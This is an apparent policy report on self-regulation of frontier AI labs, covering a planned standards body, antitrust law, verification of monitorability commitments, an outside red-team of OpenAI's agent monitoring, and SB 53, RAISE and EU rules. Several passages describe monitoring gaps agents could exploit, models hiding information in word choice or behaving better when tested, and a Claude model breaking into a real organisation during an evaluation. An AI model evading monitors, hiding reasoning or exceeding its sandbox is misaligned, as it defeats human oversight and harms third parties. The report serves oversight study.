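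OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was already talking with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a plan to launch a body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It would also define how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, which might give the Seoul commitments a common meaning.

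The working group had not decided who would have to join, or whether the new body would run tests itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some of the group doubted that the center had enough resources. The labs also had not explained how the new body would enforce its standards, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

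| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
| Government supervision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalty | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no American release for a model that fails | Not announced |

The planned body would have a structure like FINRA's but lack the legal powers that make FINRA effective. As described in September, it would be closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, although its certified auditors would improve on that programme's early years.

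The labs do not appear to have launched it by early December, but they have made a separate agreement. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. This agreement is the first of these arrangements to combine a near deadline with outside checks, and it includes both companies whose leaders had opposed the government's plan. Its value will depend on what the auditors can see, whom they tell and what happens if a lab fails.

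Labs can get outside help in writing the standards. In an October post called *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, the UK's AISI offered to help develop best practice. The institute has tested models from several labs, so it can compare them in ways that no lab could, but it cannot make a lab adopt its advice.

### Which agreements does competition law allow?

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety counts for little in that comparison. In 1978 a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

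This strictness has a good reason, because rivals that are allowed to agree to raise a standard could also agree to keep it low. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement.

The legal risk to AI labs depends on the details, but some agreements are clearly riskier than others:

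| What the labs do | Likely risk under American law |
|---|---|
| One lab adopts a safeguard by itself | Very low, because there is no agreement |
| Labs share findings about attacks or dangerous behaviour | Usually low, if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Labs write a common test that any developer can use | Usually low, if the process is open to others |
| Labs promise one another not to use a design such as latent reasoning | Substantial, because they stop competing on technology |
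| Labs delay their models together | High, because this resembles a joint cut in output |
| Labs fix prices or divide up customers | Illegal |

The labs' lawyers tend to be cautious even about the safer agreements. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* attributes this partly to the government's decision in late 2024 to withdraw its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask officials for an opinion, but the answer often takes months.

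Antitrust concerns have limited the labs' response to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese companies doing this, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But the forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter it. The labs have an obvious commercial interest in stopping distillation, so the same concerns could easily keep them from discussing whether to delay a model.

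However, competition law does not excuse everything labs have failed to do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Each lab can also decide on its own to publish its monitorability scores, test for longer or avoid latent reasoning.

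### What the Banks-Schiff bill would change

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to remove some of this uncertainty. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk on which rivals could cooperate:

1. A hostile country steals, distils or weaponises AI.
2. AI helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
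3. AI seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.
4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, monitor, control or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers.
6. Someone gains unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits a hostile country.

Companies could share information and help each other deal with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI, if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk concerned them and what they planned to restrict.

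A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith to reduce a listed risk, and that at most an "insubstantial" part of its action served any other purpose. Even then, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies if their actions were likely to increase the overall risk. The bill would not let companies use information sharing as cover for fixing prices, dividing markets or organising boycotts.

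The bill might protect a pact against latent reasoning, because the pact would restrict how labs train their models so that the models stay easy to monitor. But the pact could also save the labs money by avoiding an expensive technical race, and an opponent would argue that they agreed to it partly for that reason. The bill would help less with a promise to publish system cards, which restricts neither training nor release and is already less risky under current law.

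The Justice Department would also have to keep the companies' notices secret. Secrecy would protect sensitive details about dangerous models, but the public might never learn that labs had agreed to hold back a model, or why. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a short public summary of each agreement.

An article in Just Security cites cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 federal officials announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but companies remained unsure until Congress passed an exemption the next year. The article's authors are not neutral, since they had proposed similar legislation and their organisation advised the bill's sponsors.

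The House version, H.R. 9914, has sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. FastDemocracy's bill tracker entry, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), showed no further action as of late August. Thomas suggests that the president could instead use an existing law, the Cold War-era Defense Production Act, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust liability.

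### Labs that do not join

Even a lawful agreement can collapse if an important lab stays out. Suppose there are five equal labs, and each one that stays out takes business worth 3 from the members, who share the loss equally. With one outsider, each of the four members loses 0.75. With two, each of the three remaining members loses 2, and with three, each of the remaining two loses 4.5. If every member is willing to lose up to 1, the agreement can survive one outsider but not two.

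For most of 2026 Meta was the most prominent outsider. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). He argued in public that competition and liability already give labs reason to build safely (TechCentral, *Meta to the AI industry*, 2026). This argument holds better for harms to customers than for a disaster that mostly hurts people who aren't customers.

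Elon Musk's AI company has not joined the Frontier Model Forum, but in September Musk called for American and Chinese labs to test one another's models before release. SpaceX and Meta are both part of December's agreement on auditors, so every leading American lab has now accepted at least one common promise.

Chinese labs and developers of open-weight models will be harder to include. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results alongside any release in the year to June 2026, according to Concordia AI research cited in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Thomas would deal with foreign models through the American companies that host them. Cloud providers would be allowed to offer only models that had passed the required tests, and companies using an open-weight model would have to show that the model was on an approved list. This plan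 would not stop a determined individual, but it would cover most business use. It would need a law, because a private agreement between cloud companies to refuse certain models could be an illegal boycott.

Some developers have the opposite worry, that the large labs will shut them out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the labs' proposals a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let dominant companies write the rules for everyone. This has happened in other industries. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members to vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could be liable under antitrust law.

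A careful design could reduce this danger. Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber the industry's by two or three, and the government to decide which developers have to join. He would initially include any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ basic calculations, a threshold few models on the market have reached. That would exempt most start-ups, but not those trying to catch up with the leaders.

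### Is self-regulation enough?

Tom Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that labs need outside pressure to make decisions in the public interest. In the game above, labs would reject an agreement on readable reasoning once the tax passed 2, even if the public stood to lose far more without it. A body run by the labs has no reason to correct this, even if its staff are honest.

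Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* responds to Hassabis's request that governments share some oversight with companies. It calls the proposal "obviously self-serving" but recommends accepting it, with standards that governments can enforce and that cover more than the companies' own interests.

*Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want government oversight alongside industry standards, partly to avoid a race to the bottom. They and their critics therefore disagree more about how much power the government should have than about whether it should be involved. The body that the labs planned in September had no government oversight because Washington would not provide it, not because the labs had argued against it.

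A more practical reply is that governments lack the staff to do the job alone. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay. An industry-funded body could afford such people and change its rules quickly, but it would also hold some of the world's most sensitive information about dangerous models. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that foreign spies would target such a body, a problem FINRA has not had on the same scale. The article also describes concern that even public governors can drift from the public's priorities as their own conflicts of interest change.

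Better testing would not be enough without power over the labs. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says that labs must be required to fix the faults testers find, or the tests could become a "checkbox exercise". *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, a post on the blog freesystems by someone who helped design self-regulatory bodies for Meta, similarly concludes that a credible self-regulatory body must include the whole industry rather than follow a single lab's lead, and must have legal force.

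Thomas suggests the government could supply some of that force before Congress acts by buying AI only from developers that meet approved standards. Government contracts are valuable, but Anthropic was willing to lose them in its dispute with the Pentagon, so a lab that objected strongly enough to a standard could still refuse to meet it.

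## How could outsiders check that a lab keeps its word?

A lab that promised to keep its models readable would have trouble proving it had. Outsiders would need to know how it designs and trains its models and what it has built but not released, and these are some of its most valuable trade secrets. If rivals can't check the promise, it does little to reassure them.

A check does not have to be perfect to help. Suppose a lab in the stag hunt will keep its models readable only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will do the same, and its confidence starts at 50%. An evaluator then inspects the rival and finds nothing wrong. If the inspection would catch a cut in readability 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the lab's confidence should rise to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. If the inspection would catch a cut only 30% of the time, confidence rises to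 just 59%, and the lab still cuts. In this example, inspections have to catch at least half of all cuts to change the lab's decision.

### Checking a design without seeing it

After the Astra leak, Redwood Research called for a published policy and verified figures on opaque serial depth (the longest computation between readable points). It also wants regular outside reviews of how easy labs' models are to monitor.

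The depth figures would cover every general-purpose model in the company that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. That includes research prototypes, partly because a lab can abandon a bad design more easily at an early stage. Another reason to include them is that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack mainly on a model it never meant to release.

Ideally, each lab would report the greatest depth among the models it uses and the depth of the models its staff use most. It would also publish its method for calculating depth and apply the same method to open-weight models for comparison. If a lab found a clever way to calculate a lower depth for its own model, it would then have to use that calculation on the open-weight models too.

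An evaluator needs surprisingly few facts to check such a figure. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the depth as roughly

layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ length + 17),

where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, length is how many tokens it handles at once, and both logarithms are rounded up. For other designs, the evaluator would also have to know whether any layers run more than once and whether the model passes anything except text from one step to the next.

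Redwood suggests interviewing employees and giving them a whistleblowing channel to the evaluator, but does not explain how the interviews would work. An evaluator might question several engineers separately and check that their answers agree with one another and with the lab's figure. The evaluator would not need to see the model's code, and could publish only the final number.

Interviews would reveal little if managers could choose who took part and tell them what to say. The reporting channel makes that riskier for the lab. Suppose 50 people know a model's true design, and each has a 5% chance of reporting the lab if it publishes a false figure. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If only five people know, the chance is about 23%. A lab could therefore weaken the check by restricting knowledge of the design to a small team,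 which it may want to do anyway to prevent leaks. Employees who own valuable shares in the lab may also be much less willing to report it than this example assumes.

Who does the checking also matters, because different parties have to believe the result. Delaney and colleagues sketch ways to verify company agreements, national policies and international agreements. American labs might trust a private evaluator that already works with all of them. The Chinese government probably would not, so an international agreement might need inspectors both countries had approved.

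### Checking whether monitoring still works

Since low depth does not guarantee readable reasoning, Redwood also wants labs to share their evidence on how design and training affect monitorability. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the lab had described them accurately, run their own experiments and publish their findings. The evidence would ideally include stress tests, in which researchers push a model to misbehave without revealing it in its reasoning and see whether monitors notice. The experts would review the evidence about every six months, and perhaps also when a new method greatly increased a model's depth.

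The lab would explain in its published policy which designs it considers risky and what evidence would convince it that one was harmless. Redwood also wants labs to disclose roughly how much computing power and how many researchers they devote to risky designs. Outsiders could then spot a change of direction long before a model came out.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper by Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concentrates on what labs could add to their system cards. It recommends that labs give qualified outsiders access to raw reasoning and report four indicators:

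1. **Naturalness** is how easily a person can read the reasoning.
2. **Faithfulness** is how well the reasoning matches the way the model really reached its answer.
3. **Detection** is how much harmful behaviour the monitoring system catches.
4. **Uplift** is how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as see the actions.

Davies and Bearman (2026) updated the paper in November under the same title. They now count outside access as a separate indicator and want it to include relevant details of the model's design, because a looped model can write a chain of thought while relying on it less.

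Faithfulness is the hardest of these to measure. A model might choose its answer first and invent a justification afterwards. It might use the extra computation from writing more text without describing that computation in the text. It might also hide information in its choice of words. Researchers can look for this last problem by rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, its exact words contained information that a reader could not see. Davies and Bearman want labs to report several tests, because no single test detects all three problems.

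The paper also audits what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. All three labs fully reported uplift and partly reported the other four indicators. The paper concludes that reporting all five is feasible because at least one lab has reported each, which is a little generous given that four were reported only in part. The results are also hard to compare, because the labs define the same ideas differently and use different tests.

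Davies and Bearman don't tell labs which tests to run, partly because a lab can train a model to do well on a known test. For example, a lab could improve its naturalness score by rewarding tidy reasoning, which might teach the model to hide things. They hope that reporting several indicators would expose this, since a model with very clear reasoning would look suspicious if monitors kept missing its bad behaviour. But a lab that chooses its own tests can pick those that make it look good. A sensible compromise would be to compare labs on one public set of tests and let the evaluator add others that the labs had not seen.

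Davies and Bearman mostly left the causes of poor monitorability, such as training that puts pressure on the reasoning, out of their proposal because outsiders often can't verify them and labs are unlikely to reveal them. Redwood's proposal covers some of those causes and includes unreleased models, so it could catch a problem earlier, but it would also have labs disclose more of what they want to keep secret. In the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one commenter argues that people will overestimate safety if they rely on tests of monitorability and ignore the model's design, and suggests that labs make commitments on both.

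Even an honest report may not change what a lab does. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI's disclosure about Astra drew much criticism, including from Senator Chris Van Hollen, but OpenAI released the model anyway. According to their summary, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan have argued for a stricter approach, in which a developer that moved away from a readable chain of thought would have to show that its model had not become harder to monitor.

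### What a lab could still hide

Suppose a lab has a new model with 80 layers and a width of 16,384 (2¹⁴), which handles 1,048,576 (2²⁰) tokens at once. Each layer then adds 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93 to the model's depth. The model runs its middle 60 layers twice, so a calculation passes through 140 layers and the depth is 140 × 93 = 13,020. An open-weight model has a depth of 5,220 by the same method, so the lab can report that its own model is about 2.5 times as deep.

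This figure reveals very little. An ordinary transformer with 140 layers of the same width would have the same depth, so rivals could not tell that the lab had used loops. But they also could not tell that the lab could run those 60 layers six times instead of twice, making the model 6.8 times as deep as the open-weight one. To disclose this, the lab would also have to report the greatest depth at which the model works well, which Sheffield and colleagues suggest could be informative.

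The lab might publish four claims about the model:

| What the lab reports | What an evaluator could confirm | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No near-frontier model is more than 2.5 times as deep as the open-weight one | Engineers' answers lead to the same figure | A deeper prototype that none of those engineers knows about |
| The model's reasoning scores 3.7 out of 4 for readability | Raw reasoning chosen by the evaluator gets a similar score | Clear reasoning that isn't how the model reached its answer |
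| The monitor misses 10% of harmful acts, compared with 30% if it sees only actions | New tests give similar results | A model that behaves better when it recognises a test, or a weaker monitor in everyday use |
| The lab will seek an outside review before it exceeds four times the depth | No known model has exceeded the limit | What the lab will do if a rival exceeds it first |

A secret prototype is probably the most serious of these gaps, since all the other checks depend on knowing which models exist. An evaluator who could see how the lab divided up its computing power would be more likely to find one, because training a large model in secret would leave some of that power unaccounted for. The evaluator could still easily miss small experiments.

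The depth figure also has limits. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the unusually high depth of one open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to a flaw in their definition. They also note that the measure would not detect a switch from text to unreadable numbers in how deeply looped models communicate with one another. Redwood suggests that labs report how their agents communicate as well as depth. It also proposes measuring how much a new design improves a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning, relative to its overall ability.

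### What happened when outsiders looked inside OpenAI

Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They could read the company's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They gave OpenAI a 61-page report on how much of its agents' activity it monitored and whether agents could evade the system.

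METR and Redwood Research found several gaps that could in principle have let agents avoid monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) adds that OpenAI's monitoring system did not cover reinforcement learning when the exercise began. The indicators that Davies and Bearman propose would not have exposed this. They measure how well a monitor works when it is running, and the paper leaves aside whether it runs everywhere it should, so a lab could truthfully report excellent results for a monitor it had not switched on during training.

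OpenAI has since said it fixed every vulnerability affecting its main safeguards (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, 2026). By late October, OpenAI was also monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as Astra.

The fixes are good evidence that outside access changes what a lab does, because Rein and Kaufman describe many of the vulnerabilities as new. The evidence is weaker that the exercise caused OpenAI to extend its monitoring to training. The company was already expanding the system, and on the day the exercise began it revealed its role in the Hugging Face attack, which must have put it under heavy pressure to improve. The public still has only OpenAI's word that it fixed the vulnerabilities. METR has not evaluated that claim, though a short return visit would have been enough to settle it.

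### Can evaluators be independent?

OpenAI controlled what the public could learn from the exercise. According to Bot Mutiny, METR agreed beforehand to publish only a brief summary, and OpenAI could remove anything it considered confidential or sensitive "in its sole discretion". METR had no right to describe what OpenAI had removed. METR had more freedom after the Hugging Face attack, when it could tell readers that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement reveals no secrets, so labs have little excuse for forbidding it.

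Other labs also keep some control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. But in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more non-public information and more editorial independence than evaluators had received before. The participating labs also shared internal models and the models' raw reasoning, which shows that competing labs can all accept the same evaluator.

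An evaluator that needs a lab's money has another reason to judge it leniently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic, but the team that does the evaluations might worry more about that loss. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI.

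Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer evaluators to be paid from a shared fund or by governments. If five labs each paid a fifth of an evaluator's budget into a fund and could not withdraw early, no lab could punish a critical report by cutting off the money, but a lab could still deny the evaluator access. METR has less need of such a fund because it has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but it also depends on labs for access.

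Few people have the expertise to do these reviews, so some overlap in roles is also hard to avoid. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, for example, was one of METR's three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, publicly criticised Astra's design, and co-wrote Redwood's proposal for outside reviews. He has shown that he is willing to criticise a lab that gives him access. But organisations like Redwood and METR could gain influence and work from the reviews they recommend, and a lab that wanted to dismiss a bad result would point this out.

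### The risks of letting outsiders in

Labs have good reasons to worry about leaks. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic as saying that it would "generally seek" to share information about a model's design if it was highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that such information carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". METR had two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach sensitive information. An organisation that held the designs of every leading model would be a far more attractive target.

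This is a strong argument for verifying designs through interviews, because evaluators can't leak files they never receive. Raw reasoning is harder to protect, since evaluators have to read it. It can contain dangerous information, and rivals could use it to train their own models. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and governments. The Frontier Model Forum also does not recommend publishing raw reasoning.

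Outside testing can also lead to security breaches. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model, while using a third party's test environment, reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. Evaluators who run dangerous tests need safeguards as good as those they demand from labs.

Reviewing the labs would not take a large staff. The exercise at OpenAI took two people three weeks, or six person-weeks. Reviewing five labs twice a year on that scale would take 60 person-weeks, little more than one full-time job. A review of everything Redwood wants to cover might easily take ten times as much work, or about 13 full-time jobs. Finding 13 people with the right skills whom every lab would trust with its secrets could be harder than paying them.

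Timing is a bigger problem, because a review every six months could arrive after a lab had released several more models. Anthropic, for example, published four system cards between early June and the end of September 2026. Davies and Bearman suggest reporting every quarter or with each new model. Labs could report simpler measures, such as depth and readability, on that schedule and leave longer investigations to the six-monthly reviews. An evaluator would then at least have a recent figure to compare with what it found inside the lab.

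## What do the laws in force require labs to disclose?

The largest AI labs must now meet a legal minimum for disclosure, though labs can still turn away outside reviewers. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the European Union has been able to enforce its AI Act against developers of frontier models since 2 August. New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a law that phases in from the same date. Only the EU's law deals directly with whether people can read a model's reasoning.

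### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk practices and relies on government to verify their claims.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ basic calculations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must:

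1. Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight.
2. Publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, or earlier. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report.
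3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.
4. Report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but their release reports need only basic facts such as the model's intended uses.

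Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Many of these duties require a lab to describe what it does but don't set how much it must do. The framework has to explain how the lab uses outside assessors, but a lab could report that it uses them very little. The word "any" in the third duty also leaves the amount of work up to the lab. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, points out in its proposed amendments to SB 53 that a lab can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly.

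SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This could make voluntary disclosure more credible. For example, California law doesn't require labs to publish a monitorability score, but a lab that fabricated one to show that its model was under control would be taking a legal risk.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and they require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow coverage to late amendments. The new protections would probably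 not cover an engineer who designed a model's layers and knew that the lab had misdescribed them. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that broke no law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed a stricter law in 2025 and then rewrote it to match California's before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

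The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions, its list of subjects for the framework and its release report almost word for word. It differs in several ways:

- A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it has good reason to believe that one has happened.
- A large developer must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's main owners and contacts but does not describe its models.
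- The new office must approve any alternative to quarterly summaries of internal risks. In California the developer only has to announce its schedule.
- The labs pay for the office, which can write rules and consider further reporting requirements.
- The act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

The office's power to write rules may turn out to be the most important difference. If the office wanted labs to report monitorability, it could try to require this without a new law. A lab might challenge such a rule in court, but the act expressly mentions additional reporting that would help safety and transparency.

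### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest model rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The threshold is 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American one. It captured every frontier model at the time, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for developers of these models: evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The systemic risks include loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

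Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes. It can also restrict a model's availability and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while others have to demonstrate compliance in their own way. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

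According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report before release and update it as risks change. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for a high-level description of the model's architecture and how it differs from the developer's earlier models. It also calls for information about developments that could change the risks from AI more widely, including new architectures that make models materially more efficient or capable, and anything that might weaken safeguards, such as a chain of thought that is harder for people to read.

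Constantin points out that the code thereby turns the reports on monitorability that researchers requested in 2025 into a filing with a regulator. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the code also mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as one possible safety measure. But the code sets no minimum level of monitorability and no limit on opaque serial depth. A lab can report that its model's reasoning has become much harder to read and still release the model, if it can justify the remaining risk.

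### Does federal law override the state laws?

As of late November 2026, no federal law or order had overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat federal rules as overriding some state AI laws, such as Colorado's, where the two conflict.

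Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) stresses that none of these is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. EPIC is right about the executive order, which can start lawsuits, but a court would have to agree that the state law was invalid. Congress could override the states directly, and House members have proposed bills that would do so in part, one of them for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

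The threat may still influence states. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. In July, by contrast, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws are similar enough to work as a national standard, because labs will offer the same models in every state.

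### How the rules compare

The penalties in the table are maximums, shown against the revenue of a hypothetical lab that earns $20 billion a year.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitorability | No specific duty, but the framework must cover models that get around oversight | Same | The developer tells the AI Office if reasoning becomes harder to read |
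| Unreleased models | Confidential summaries of any risk assessments of internal use | Same | Duties start during development if the model is meant for the EU market; unclear for purely internal models |
| Outside testing | The developer describes its use of outsiders but need not hire any | Same | Signatories use independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Redaction | Trade secrets, security and public safety, with an explanation | Same | The AI Office gets a full report; any public summary can omit sensitive details |
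| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation (0.005% of revenue) | $1 million, then $3 million (0.005%, then 0.015%) | 3% of turnover ($600 million) |

The hypothetical lab earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. Suppose it could save $10 million by skipping a required disclosure, with a one-in-four chance of paying a penalty. Disclosure would be cheaper on average only if the penalty exceeded $40 million. California could impose a penalty that large only by proving more than 40 violations, and SB 53 does not explain how to count them. A finding that a lab had lied about catastrophic risk might cost it more in lost customers than in fines, but that deterrent works best for labs whose customers care, and it existed to some extent before the law.

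The rules on redaction also give labs a lot of discretion. In California and New York, a lab can remove whatever is necessary to protect a trade secret, and a model's architecture is an obvious candidate. The lab has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Illinois will let auditors see the unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but the audits do not begin until 2028.

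### What a lab would have to tell about a looped model

Suppose the same lab, which has signed the EU's code, builds a model with much greater recurrent depth than its last one, so the new model can reason far more before it writes anything. Training starts in February 2027, employees begin using the model in May, and the lab releases it worldwide in September.

**February.** Once the lab knows that the model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, the AI Act gives it two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification reveals that a large model is coming but doesn't have to explain the model's design. The lab doesn't have to tell California or New York anything about the model yet.

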